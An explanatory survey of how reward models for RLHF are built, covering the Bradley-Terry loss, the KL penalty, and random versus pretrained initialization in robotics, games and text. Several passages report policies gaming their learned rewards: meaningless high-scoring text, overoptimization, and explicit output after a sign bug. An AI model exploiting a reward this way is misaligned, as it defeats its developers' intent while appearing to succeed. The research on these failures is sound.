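# Reward model design: pretrained or from scratch, and why no recipe is settled

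## What a reward model is, and what "from scratch" can mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's output, as a stand-in for human judgement during training. People cannot grade every response a language model produces while it learns, so researchers collect a limited number of human judgements, train the reward model on them and use it to grade the rest. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into the instruction-following InstructGPT, and later to train ChatGPT.

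Most reward models for text are language models with a small change at the output end. *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a widely read 2022 guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gave two starting points without favoring either: a fine-tuned language model or one trained from scratch. Developers have not settled on a common approach since. Some of the confusion comes from the term "from scratch", which can describe at least three procedures that have little in common.

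### Why training needs a learned scorer

Reinforcement learning trains a model, known as the policy, by giving its outputs a numerical reward and making the outputs that earn more reward more likely. When a program can compute the reward, as with the score in a video game, that program is enough, but many goals have no such program. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function, although most people can recognise a scrambled egg.

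Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to supply rewards because having a person give them directly would be "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. The network learned to predict the answers, and the agent trained on those predictions. The experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and the feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

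Text policies also train on many more episodes than humans label. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. Each policy trained on two million episodes, each made up of one prompt and one response. The researchers had at most 60,000 human labels, or about one for every 33 episodes. For the style tasks, 5,000 labels were enough.

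### From comparisons to scores

The usual procedure begins with comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took Reddit posts, sampled summaries from several models, and asked labelers which of two summaries was better. One prompt, two responses and a label make up a preference pair. Ziegler and colleagues at first collected ratings from 1 to 10, which worked badly, even though rating seems simpler and in principle gives more information per label. Two good labelers would often use the scale differently, and a labeler's own scores drifted as the policy and its samples changed.

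To turn comparisons into scores, researchers nearly always use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden strength and that a labeler's choice is a noisy reading of the difference. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) gives the right-hand form. Christiano and colleagues compared it to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

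Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until the choices that labelers actually made become as probable as possible. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is 0.69. If the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler chose B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17. The correction is larger when the model gave the labeler's choice a lower probability. If the labeler chose A, training pushes A's score up and B's down, with a gradient of magnitude 0.31 on each score. If the labeler chose B, training pushes the scores the other way, with a magnitude of 0.69. For a pair that the model already separates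 by 3 points in the right order, the magnitude is less than 0.05.

Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss do not change. The same holds if 5 is added to the scores of every response to just one prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, states in a formal proposition. So a score of 6.2 does not mean "good" on any absolute scale, and pairwise training alone gives no reason to think that a response scoring 6.2 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 5.4 on another. Developers have to set the zero point themselves. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

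The Bradley-Terry model assumes that labelers almost never make mistakes on easy pairs, because its predicted probability approaches 1 as the gap between two responses' scores grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that any given answer from their contractors was random. The model also gives each response only one score, so it can't distinguish two groups of labelers with opposite tastes from one group that finds the responses about equally good. *From Approximation to Emergence* attributes the model's popularity to its simple loss, which seems fair.

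Turning a language model into a reward model takes only a small change in code. A language model reads a text and, at each position, outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The backbone, which is the main body of the network, computes a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and a final layer, the head, turns that list into the probabilities. *Reward Modeling*, Lambert's chapter in an online textbook on RLHF, describes the default build, in which the developer attaches a head with a single output and uses its value at the last token of the response as the score. Both responses in a pair go through the same network, and the loss compares their scores.

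### From scores to a policy

Once the scorer exists, developers can train the policy against it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the sequence that became standard with InstructGPT. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers by human writers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then fitted a reward model to rankings of model outputs. Finally, they used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the SFT model to earn higher scores for its responses to new prompts. Developers can repeat the later steps by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and fitting a new reward model.

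Left to itself, this process goes wrong. The reward model has seen only a narrow range of text, and a policy that wanders outside it can find strings that score well and mean nothing. When Ziegler and colleagues switched off their safeguard, the policy wrote runs of repeated words with exclamation marks. The safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and the full objective is to maximize the average of

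r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

over prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself generates. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the one from which the policy started. In words: take the reward model's score, and subtract β times the logarithm of how much likelier the response has become. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. The reference model writes nothing during this step. It only reads the policy's response and reports how probable it would have found it.

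Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles. At that setting, a response that scores 1.2 and has become 7.4 times more likely than it was (the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2) loses 0.2 to the penalty and nets 1.0. The ideal policy, meaning the one that maximizes the objective, gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model found responses A and B from above, scored 1.2 and 0.4, equally likely. With β at 1, the ideal policy makes A about 2.2 times as likely as B. With β at 0.1, it makes A nearly 3,000 times as likely. Adding 5 to both scores again makes no difference, but doubling both has the same effect as halving β. The spread of the scores therefore matters in training, even though it doesn't affect which response in a pair ranks higher. Real training runs stop short of the ideal policy. In a test with a known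 reward, Ziegler and colleagues still measured a considerable gap after two million episodes.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy trying varied responses, when it might otherwise settle on one, and it keeps those responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty cannot correct a bad score. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this by accident when a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The policy stayed fluent but learned overnight to produce the sexually explicit text that labelers were told to rate lowest. Overoptimization is a subtler version of the problem, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

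A reward model is also useful without further training of the policy. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Researchers like this method for experiments because N is easy to vary. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for instance, uses 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts and grades the selected ones with a larger reward model in place of human judgement.

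### What the Hugging Face guide claims

Hugging Face wrote that a reward model could be "another fine-tuned LM or a LM trained from scratch on the preference data". It then mentioned Anthropic's practice of preference pretraining, an extra round of training on inexpensive comparisons from the web, and added that "no one base model is considered the clear best choice".

The page still carried both statements in July 2026, although its editors had added the Llama 2 paper of 2023 to the reading list and thanked a reader for finding a mistake in the description of the KL penalty. An unrevised sentence in a blog post is weak evidence about the state of a field, but the post's lead author has said much the same in newer work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes best practices for reward models as "not strongly established" and dependent on the area of application.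 Lambert also notes that many popular works have modified the Bradley-Terry loss, but none of the changes has become standard.

The guide presents both options, but it names no reward model for text that was trained from scratch. Its one example, Anthropic's, was pretrained. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that all of those reward models went through ordinary language pretraining on a large corpus before they were trained on comparisons. The guide puts the typical preference dataset at about 50,000 labelled samples. A label that picks one of two responses carries at most one bit of information, so 50,000 labels hold at most about six kilobytes. That may be enough to teach a network which of the things it already recognizes people like, but it seems too little to teach it to read.

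### Three meanings of "from scratch"

Taken literally, "from scratch" means that all the weights start as random numbers and are trained only on the preference data. Reward models of this kind exist outside language. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), a reinforcement-learning paper, includes a procedure that randomly initializes a reward model and fits it to pairs of trajectories (records of an agent's states and actions), with one of each pair marked as better. The fitted model then adds rewards to the data used to train a policy. None of this data is text, so the reward model doesn't have to learn language.

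People who work with language models often use "from scratch" in a much weaker sense. Ziegler and colleagues recommend that developers "retrain the reward model from scratch on all data collected so far" whenever new labels arrive. At each retraining, they put a new random linear layer on top of the pretrained language model and trained for one pass through the labels. The language model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and an internal representation 1,280 numbers wide, so the random part came to about 1,280 weights, fewer than two in every million. They discarded the previous reward model's fit to the labels but kept everything GPT-2 had learned about English in pretraining. The same paper also uses "from scratch" literally, for the original training of GPT-2 on web text.

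Most reward models for text start as a pretrained backbone with a new head. Stiennon and colleagues added a "randomly initialized linear head" to a model already fine-tuned on summaries. Ouyang and colleagues removed the last layer of their supervised fine-tuned model and trained the rest to output a score. The recipe has hardly changed since. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) defines a reward model as a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, with a scalar head in place of its token-predicting layer, trained starting from an instruction-tuned model.

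Someone might also call a reward model "from scratch" because a team built it for general use from a very large set of comparisons, rather than adapting a model to a few thousand labels for one task. The Qwen team at Alibaba and researchers at Fudan University did this in *WorldPM* (2025), training models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from public forums. They offer the result as a foundation for fine-tuning on smaller preference sets. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also puts a large pre-training stage before fine-tuning on 150,000 manually labelled examples, each with one prompt and three candidate responses. Projects like these enlarge the preference stage without making the starting weights random. WorldPM starts from base models, and their size affects its results.

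From here on, "from scratch" means that all of a reward model's weights start random and are trained only on preference data. This excludes a pretrained backbone with a new head, as well as a large general reward model built from a language model.

### Four choices that depend on each other

The designer of a reward model has to settle four things: the starting weights, the form of the output (such as a single number or a written verdict), the data and its labels, and how developers will use the scores. A decision about one often changes what is sensible, or even possible, for another, so studying them separately and combining the best options may not work.

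The form of a reward model's output usually depends on the kind of labels it is trained on, and Lambert describes the pairings. With comparisons between two responses, the model gives each response a single score at its end and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Labels that mark a whole answer as correct or incorrect need no pairs, and the model usually predicts at every token how likely the answer is to be right. With labels on separate steps of an argument, the model makes a prediction at the end of each step. A team with only one kind of label must therefore choose a design that fits it or convert the labels and lose information. For example, the common practice of reducing graded ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" discards how much better the chosen response was.

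The output form also limits which weights a reward model can start from. A model that gives its verdict in words must be able to write before it can learn to judge, which in practice rules out random weights. It can also learn from data that a scalar model has no obvious way to use. *GRAM* (2025), a generative reward model of this kind, first learns to generate pairs of responses to prompts, with no indication of which response is better, and then learns to state a preference.

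The intended use of a reward model can determine the size of its backbone. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters but used reward models of only 6 billion, partly to save compute. They also used the reward model's weights to initialize PPO's value function, a second network that estimates how much reward a half-finished response will go on to earn. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value function. A developer who wanted the reward model only for best-of-N selection would not need a value function and might well have chosen a different size.

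How a reward model is used also affects what data it needs. During training, the policy moves away from its starting point, so a reward model fitted only to the starting policy's outputs has to grade outputs unlike those it was fitted to. Ziegler and colleagues tested collecting labels on the current policy's outputs throughout training. In summarization, labelers preferred the resulting summaries for roughly 65% of articles over those of a policy trained on a fixed dataset. Collecting labels this way did not improve results on the two style tasks.

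The effects of the starting weights and the data are perhaps the hardest to separate, since both influence which responses a finished model scores highly. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that they score text from the language model they were built on slightly higher. A reward model built on Llama, for example, tends to give Llama's responses a little more credit than other reward models do. This pattern remained when the analysis grouped reward models by the source of their training data. The grouping matters because preference datasets often contain responses from the same family of models, which could produce the pattern without any effect from the starting weights. Reward models trained on data from the Tulu project did score Tulu's responses higher.

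## Reward models trained from random weights

Outside language, reward models usually start from random weights. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as normal practice for agents, meaning programs that play a game or control a robot. The networks are small and judge a narrow range of behavior, and a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons are often enough to train them. There is much less evidence about whether this could work for text.

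### Simulated robots and Atari games

For simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used a reward model with two hidden layers of 64 units each. It takes the robot's sensor readings and action at one moment and outputs a reward for that moment. A 1.5-second clip contains 15 to 60 such moments. The researchers added up the rewards in each clip and applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the two totals. The labeler never marks which moment made one clip better, so the model has to learn the reward for each moment from many comparisons.

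With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. However, training was less stable, and each human-feedback result comes from a single run. With 1,400 synthetic labels, which a program computed from the true reward, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also gives credit to behavior that usually comes before a reward.

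These tasks are among the easiest for reward learning. The true reward in each is a quadratic function of the network's inputs, which are quantities the simulator had already measured. According to a footnote, a simpler method would have been enough for these tasks alone.

Atari games are harder because the input is an image. The reward model took as input four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, with the score display blacked out so that the model could not rely on it. The network had four convolutional layers with 16 filters each, followed by a layer of 64 units and a single output. By a rough count, it had between 65,000 and 215,000 weights, depending on how it handled the edges of the image. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used for text had 774 million weights.

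Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons per game, and the results were mixed:

- In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward.
- In Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic labels eventually got near that level, but more slowly. With human labels, the Qbert agent failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.
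- In Space Invaders and Breakout, synthetic labels never matched the true reward, though the agents improved a great deal.
- In Enduro, a racing game, human labels beat the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns anything, whereas the labelers rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

In the paper, "pretraining" the Atari reward model apparently means making 200 passes over the first comparisons before the policy starts to learn. It uses no outside data. To guard against overfitting, the researchers averaged three separately trained networks, held back part of the data to check each one, and randomly switched off units during training.

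They also kept collecting labels as the policy improved. When they used only labels from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. One Pong agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

The method also worked where no reward function existed. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour.

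### A recent case with mixed accuracy

Researchers still use small reward models of this kind, often as baselines. The draft paper *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) proposes a way to train a policy from comparisons without a reward model. The method credits an action according to how often the rest of its trajectory beats the rest of other trajectories, starting from the same time step. As a baseline, Yu trained a reward model on the same comparisons and used it to train a policy with PPO.

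The reward model has two hidden layers of 128 units and takes the state and action as input. Yu does not say how its weights were initialized, but they were almost certainly random, since the paper mentions no pretrained weights and the network is small and takes raw simulator values.

The table gives the final return (the total true reward in an episode), averaged over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred option the higher reward.

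| Task | Reward model accuracy | Return with reward model and PPO | Return without a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 2371 ± 690 | 1481 ± 162 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 1827 ± 162 | 1881 ± 414 |
| Acrobot | 0.80 | −208 ± 110 | −128 ± 94 |
| LunarLander | 0.70 | 205 ± 11 | 262 ± 4 |

Yu judges the two approaches comparable overall. The reward model did significantly worse only on LunarLander, where a simulated craft has to land gently on a pad. It explained just 70% of the comparisons there, and Yu concludes that developers should check what share of comparisons a reward model explains before relying on it.

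The reason for the low accuracy is unclear. A program computed the labels without noise from the simulator's step-by-step rewards, so there was a formula for the network to learn. The formula may depend on information missing from the state and action, or the network may have needed more training. Yu did not test a pretrained reward model, so the result is not evidence that random weights were the cause.

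A randomly initialized reward model arbitrarily gives some states higher rewards than others before it is trained on any labels, and a policy may start to pursue those states. *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared common initialization schemes in two small grid worlds and found that the starting rewards varied considerably. It used unlabelled trajectories to make these rewards nearly uniform, which also improved performance. Setting every weight to zero makes them uniform too, but it performed poorly.

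*RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, trains its reward model to predict an automatically computed exploration bonus before introducing preference labels, so the model is not strictly trained from scratch.

### Pretrained features against random projections

Jelley and colleagues ran the most direct test of pretrained features in a game, using the console game *Bleeding Edge*. Players begin by running to one of three pads that launch them onto the main map. The researchers trained their agent, a transformer with 103 million parameters, to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. They then fine-tuned it on 300 successful runs to make it always choose one particular pad.

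The fine-tuned agent produced 1,000 runs for training reward models and 1,400 for testing them. A program labelled pairs of runs, ranking those that reached the chosen pad first, those that reached another pad second, and those that reached none last. Within each group, it ranked faster runs higher.

The researchers then built two kinds of reward model. The first used the frozen agent to turn each time step into 1,024 numbers, and the second used a fixed random linear layer to turn each frame's pixels into 512 numbers. In both, a small trainable network converted the numbers for the whole run into a score.

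The reward models with the agent's features were more accurate at every dataset size, up to about 500,000 comparisons. They passed 90% accuracy with about 100 comparisons. Accuracy with the random projections varied widely.

The 100 comparisons come from very few runs, because Jelley and colleagues compared every pair within a set of runs, and 15 runs make 105 pairs. The order of those 15 runs determines all 105 answers, so the labels carry at most about 40 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible orderings). The agent's features must therefore already have separated the runs roughly correctly.

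The result is weaker evidence about training from scratch, because Jelley and colleagues never trained their model's random layer. In Christiano's Atari model, every layer learned from the comparisons, so the network could develop features that suited the task.

The agent's features were also twice as wide as the random projections and covered 32 time steps, while each projection covered a single frame. The agent had also been trained on this game and had produced the runs being judged. The experiment shows that imitation learning produces features that help predict preferences, but not how well a randomly initialized network would have done if fully trained, with either 100 comparisons or 500,000.

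### Vision-language models in robotics

Recent robotics research has turned to vision-language models pretrained on large collections of images and text. *Robometer* (2026) describes a general reward model for robots built on one of these models. Its developers replaced the pretrained model with a scaled-up version of the architecture from ReWiND, an earlier robot reward model, and performance fell severely on every measure. They conclude that large-scale pretraining is essential. However, the swap changed the architecture as well as the weights, so the change in architecture may have caused some of the drop.

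Studies of robot policies offer cleaner comparisons. *VLM4VLA* (2026) trained three models from both pretrained and random weights, using the same settings. With random weights, scores on the Simpler-Bridge benchmark fell from 48.0 to 15.75, from 46.95 to 18.20, and from 55.25 to 14.50. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also found random initialization substantially worse on all its benchmarks.

These policies learn from demonstrations, which give the right action at every step and so contain far more information than preference labels. If policies trained from random weights do badly even with that much information, reward models that start from random weights seem unlikely to do well with less. But judging is often easier than acting, so a reward model may not need everything a policy needs.

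Pretraining helps most when there is almost no data for the task. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) used one expert demonstration per task. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, judged success without further training and did significantly better than a reward model fine-tuned on those demonstrations.

A general model is not always the best scorer, though. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) points out that vision-language models are not trained to give smooth or calibrated scores from one moment to the next. They are useful for coarse judgements, but small inconsistencies in their scores can mislead a policy that is rewarded at every step. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses a vision-language model to label pairs and trains a separate comparison network on the labels. This consistently worked better than querying the vision-language model directly while the policy was learning, and it took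 less compute to run. It can therefore be worth training a separate network even when a strong pretrained model is available, as long as the pretrained model supplies the labels.

None of these comparisons changes only the starting weights of a reward model.

### Why text is harder

A text reward model must handle far more varied input than an Atari one, and before training it has less built-in structure to help it generalize. A convolutional layer applies the same filter across an entire image, so what it learns about a ball in one corner also applies in the others. In a new text network, each token starts as its own random list of numbers, so the lists for "superb" and "excellent" have no more in common than those for "superb" and "carburetor". If labelers prefer a summary that contains "superb", the network learns nothing about "excellent" until it has seen enough text to connect the two.

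Text comparisons are also slow to collect. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips, but *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) assumes five minutes for a pair of summaries. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take more than four years of full-time work.

Even 100,000 comparisons contain little information. At one bit per label, they hold at most 12.5 kilobytes. Language pretraining uses trillions of tokens. If a model learned only one bit from each token, a trillion tokens would still supply ten million times as much information.

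A difference this large is a good argument for pretraining, but it does not prove that training from scratch must fail. A network can learn something useful from fewer bits than it has weights. Christiano's labelers could choose either clip or call a tie, so each answer carried at most about 1.6 bits, and 5,500 answers came to less than 9,000 bits. That was enough to train a network with at least 65,000 weights to play Pong. The bit count limits only what the labels can specify, and much of what a network learns also depends on its architecture and the inputs it sees.

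The argument also doesn't establish how many comparisons are enough, because that depends on what the reward model has to learn. A preference for short answers might take very few bits to learn, while judging a mathematical proof would take many more. WorldPM's 15 million comparisons could carry 150 times as much information as 100,000, but we can't tell from the argument whether that would be enough.

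### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published the obvious test, which is to train a text reward model from random weights and compare it with the same network after language pretraining.

Some papers present pretraining as a requirement. For example, *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) states that reward models "always require pretrained large language models" and cites *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The relevant experiments in the cited paper show that preference pretraining, an extra stage after language pretraining, lets a model learn more from a small preference dataset. This is evidence that more pretraining helps, but it doesn't show how a reward model performs without any pretraining.

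Gleave and Irving argue more carefully that pretraining greatly reduces the number of labels needed. They infer this from fine-tuned models that learned to write good summaries from fewer than 100,000 comparisons. Their conclusion is very likely true, but they had no model trained from scratch to test it against.

The closest comparison on text comes from *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), which tested several models for scoring summaries. Some read the text with small recurrent networks, and one used BERT, an early pretrained language model. The BERT version gave the best results overall, which is consistent with pretraining helping. But it also had a different architecture and a larger final network, and the recurrent models may have used pretrained word representations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

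A text reward model trained from scratch would have some advantages if it worked. It could not inherit biases from a language model, and its mistakes might be easier to detect. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and see where they disagree. Gleave and Irving tried this with reward models for summaries. They started each one from the same pretrained language model, gave it a new random final layer, and fine-tuned the whole network.

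The disagreement predicted the models' errors poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.36. When the researchers used it to choose which 4,096 pairs to label, the resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen pairs. Gleave and Irving suspect that the copies were too similar because they shared a starting point, a problem that does not arise when each model is trained from scratch. To get some variety while keeping the knowledge of language that pretraining provides, they suggest pretraining several smaller language models separately.

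A fair test of random weights on text would compare a pretrained network with a random one, each on its own training schedule, across a wide range of dataset sizes. Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. That suits a pretrained network but would probably leave a random one badly undertrained. The pretrained network would almost certainly perform better with 50,000 comparisons, but the gap might be much smaller with 15 million, and nobody seems to have measured it.

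## Starting from a pretrained language model

Developers who build a reward model from an existing language model choose which model to start from, how many of its weights to retrain, and whether to train it on cheap comparisons before the final preference data. Researchers have tested all three choices, and the benefits often depend on how much preference data the developer has.

### From word predictor to scorer

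Developers usually build a reward model from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a language model's weights, by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a head that outputs a single score. The replaced layer can be large. The biggest model in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Anthropic's 2021 study, had 52 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. Its proportions imply that it represented each position in a text with about 8,192 numbers. With those dimensions, the next-token layer has about 537 million weights and the scoring head has about 8,192.

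The head usually uses the last token's features because each position in a standard language model can draw only on the text up to that point, so only those features can reflect the whole response.

The head's weights start out random, so its first scores are meaningless. During training, gradients from the Bradley-Terry loss update both the head and the backbone.

Developers train the backbone with a low learning rate, which keeps each update small, so that a few thousand preference pairs do not overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, used a learning rate of 0.001 when they trained only a new head and 0.00001 when they also trained the backbone. *WorldPM* used 0.000003.

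Teams vary the details. Two changes helped Anthropic: it added a special end marker to each text and read the score there, and it kept training the model to predict the better text in each pair word by word.

Li and colleagues averaged the features over all response tokens instead of using only the last one. In quick tests on stored features, the last token looked best for three of their four model sizes, but averaging scored 7.5 points higher in the one full training run that compared them. They froze the backbone in these experiments, so it could not learn to gather the information used by the head at the last position. The choice may matter less when the backbone is trained too.

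### Choosing the checkpoint

Many developers start from a popular model. In December 2024, about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, were built on Llama 3 models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this was a good default.

The researchers turned 40 chat models, with 494 million to 10.3 billion parameters, into reward models by training each for one pass through the same preference dataset. They tried ten learning rates for every model and kept the version that did best on held-out pairs, so no model family had to use settings tuned for another. They also trained versions that predict ratings on several qualities instead of a preference.

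They then sorted the models into three size groups and compared each with the Llama 3 model in its group. The best alternative scored between 3% and 14% higher on RewardBench, depending on the group and the training method. These gains are relative, so a 14% gain would raise a score of 70 to about 80. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models were the most reliable alternatives.

The experiments took about 4,500 GPU-hours, which is a lot to repeat whenever new models come out, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a way to predict which models would make good reward models. They compared the reward models' scores with the original models' results on 33 common benchmarks. Some of the correlations were 0.8 or higher, and the best predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. However, the top models on any single benchmark overlapped only partly with those that made the best reward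 models, so a benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones can still rank the strongest few poorly.

A small regression model did better, using the number of parameters and scores on four benchmarks: two on coding, one on toxic language and one on following instructions. Its picks overlapped with the true top five to ten models about 18% more on average than those of the best-correlated benchmark. The final regression was fitted to all 40 models and apparently tested on the same ones, so it may do less well on new models. Adding estimates of what text each model was pretrained on cut the regression's average error from 3.2% to 1.7%.

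A developer also has to choose among checkpoints from different stages of the same model's training. The Tulu 3 project released its model after SFT and after each later stage, and Ahrabian and colleagues built a reward model from each release.

The table shows RewardBench results for the checkpoints, which all derive from Llama-3.1-8B. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The last stage of Tulu 3 uses verifiable rewards.

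| Starting checkpoint | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretraining only | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3, final | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Hermes 3 (SFT and DPO) | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

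Starting from the SFT checkpoint raised the overall score by 11.3 points, or 15.5%. Most of the improvement came from safety and from the harder chat questions, on which the model without SFT did little better than guessing. Ahrabian and colleagues think SFT helps because it exposes the model to many examples of this kind. The overall score also includes an easier chat category, where every model scored between 93 and 96.

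The later Tulu stages lowered the score by 3% to 5% compared with the SFT checkpoint. Reasoning fell the most, which is odd because the final stage is meant to improve mathematics. This may be because 69% of RewardBench's reasoning questions are about code. Ahrabian and colleagues also suggest that alignment training slightly damages other abilities. However, the evidence for a decline comes from one series of checkpoints. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also a finished chat model, came within a point of the Tulu SFT checkpoint.

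These findings support the older practice of Stiennon and Ouyang, who built their reward models from SFT models. But the findings come from a single benchmark, and Ahrabian and colleagues did not train any policies with their reward models. A ten-point advantage on RewardBench may not lead to a better policy.

The dataset was also small. It belongs to HelpSteer2, which WorldPM puts at about 7,000 comparisons. A model with SFT has already learned how to read a conversation with an assistant, but a model without SFT has to learn this from the comparisons, along with which replies people prefer. The gap might be much smaller with several hundred thousand comparisons, and Ahrabian and colleagues accept that larger datasets could change the behavior of some models.

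### How much of the network to retrain

Most of the reward models described so far use full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The alternative that takes the least compute is a linear probe, in which the developer freezes the backbone and trains only the head. The score is then a weighted sum of features the language model already computes.

Low-rank adapters are a compromise between probes and full fine-tuning. They leave each original weight matrix unchanged and add a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 weights to train, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. Li and colleagues compared probes with full fine-tuning but did not test adapters for reward models, so their results don't show how much of the gap an adapter would close.

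Their experiments used Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read both images and text. The probe for the 2-billion-parameter model had just 2,048 weights. Li and colleagues trained it on image captions from the web, without human preference labels. For each caption, a program made a worse version, for example by changing the color of a fence from red to blue, and the probe learned to score the original higher. They did, however, use one labelled benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, to choose which layer the probe would read.

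The probe worked best 4 layers below the top in the 2-billion-parameter model, 6 below in the 4-billion model, and 12 below in the 8-billion and 32-billion models. In the 4-billion model, moving the probe from the last layer to the best one improved accuracy by 5.8 points on the five benchmark categories that Li and colleagues considered most informative. The last layers of a language model prepare its next-word prediction and may discard information useful for judging a response.

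To compare probes with full fine-tuning, Li and colleagues also trained on RLAIF-V, a public set of preference pairs based on AI feedback. The table gives accuracy for the 2-billion-parameter model with 15,000 pairs of each kind. The VL-RewardBench column excludes the 326 questions that overlap with RLAIF-V.

| Training pairs | What was trained | New pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
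|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited captions | Probe | 82.0% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| RLAIF-V | Probe | 55.1% | 57.7% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Language backbone and head | 63.7% | 68.6% | 72.7% |

When trained on the RLAIF-V pairs, the fully fine-tuned model was clearly better than the probe. The probe was close to chance at picking the preferred response in new pairs from the same dataset. On Multimodal RewardBench, it was only slightly better than the untrained model, which scored 56.3% when Li and colleagues ranked responses by the probability it gave them. When trained on edited captions instead, the probe came close to the fully fine-tuned model on one benchmark and did slightly better on the other.

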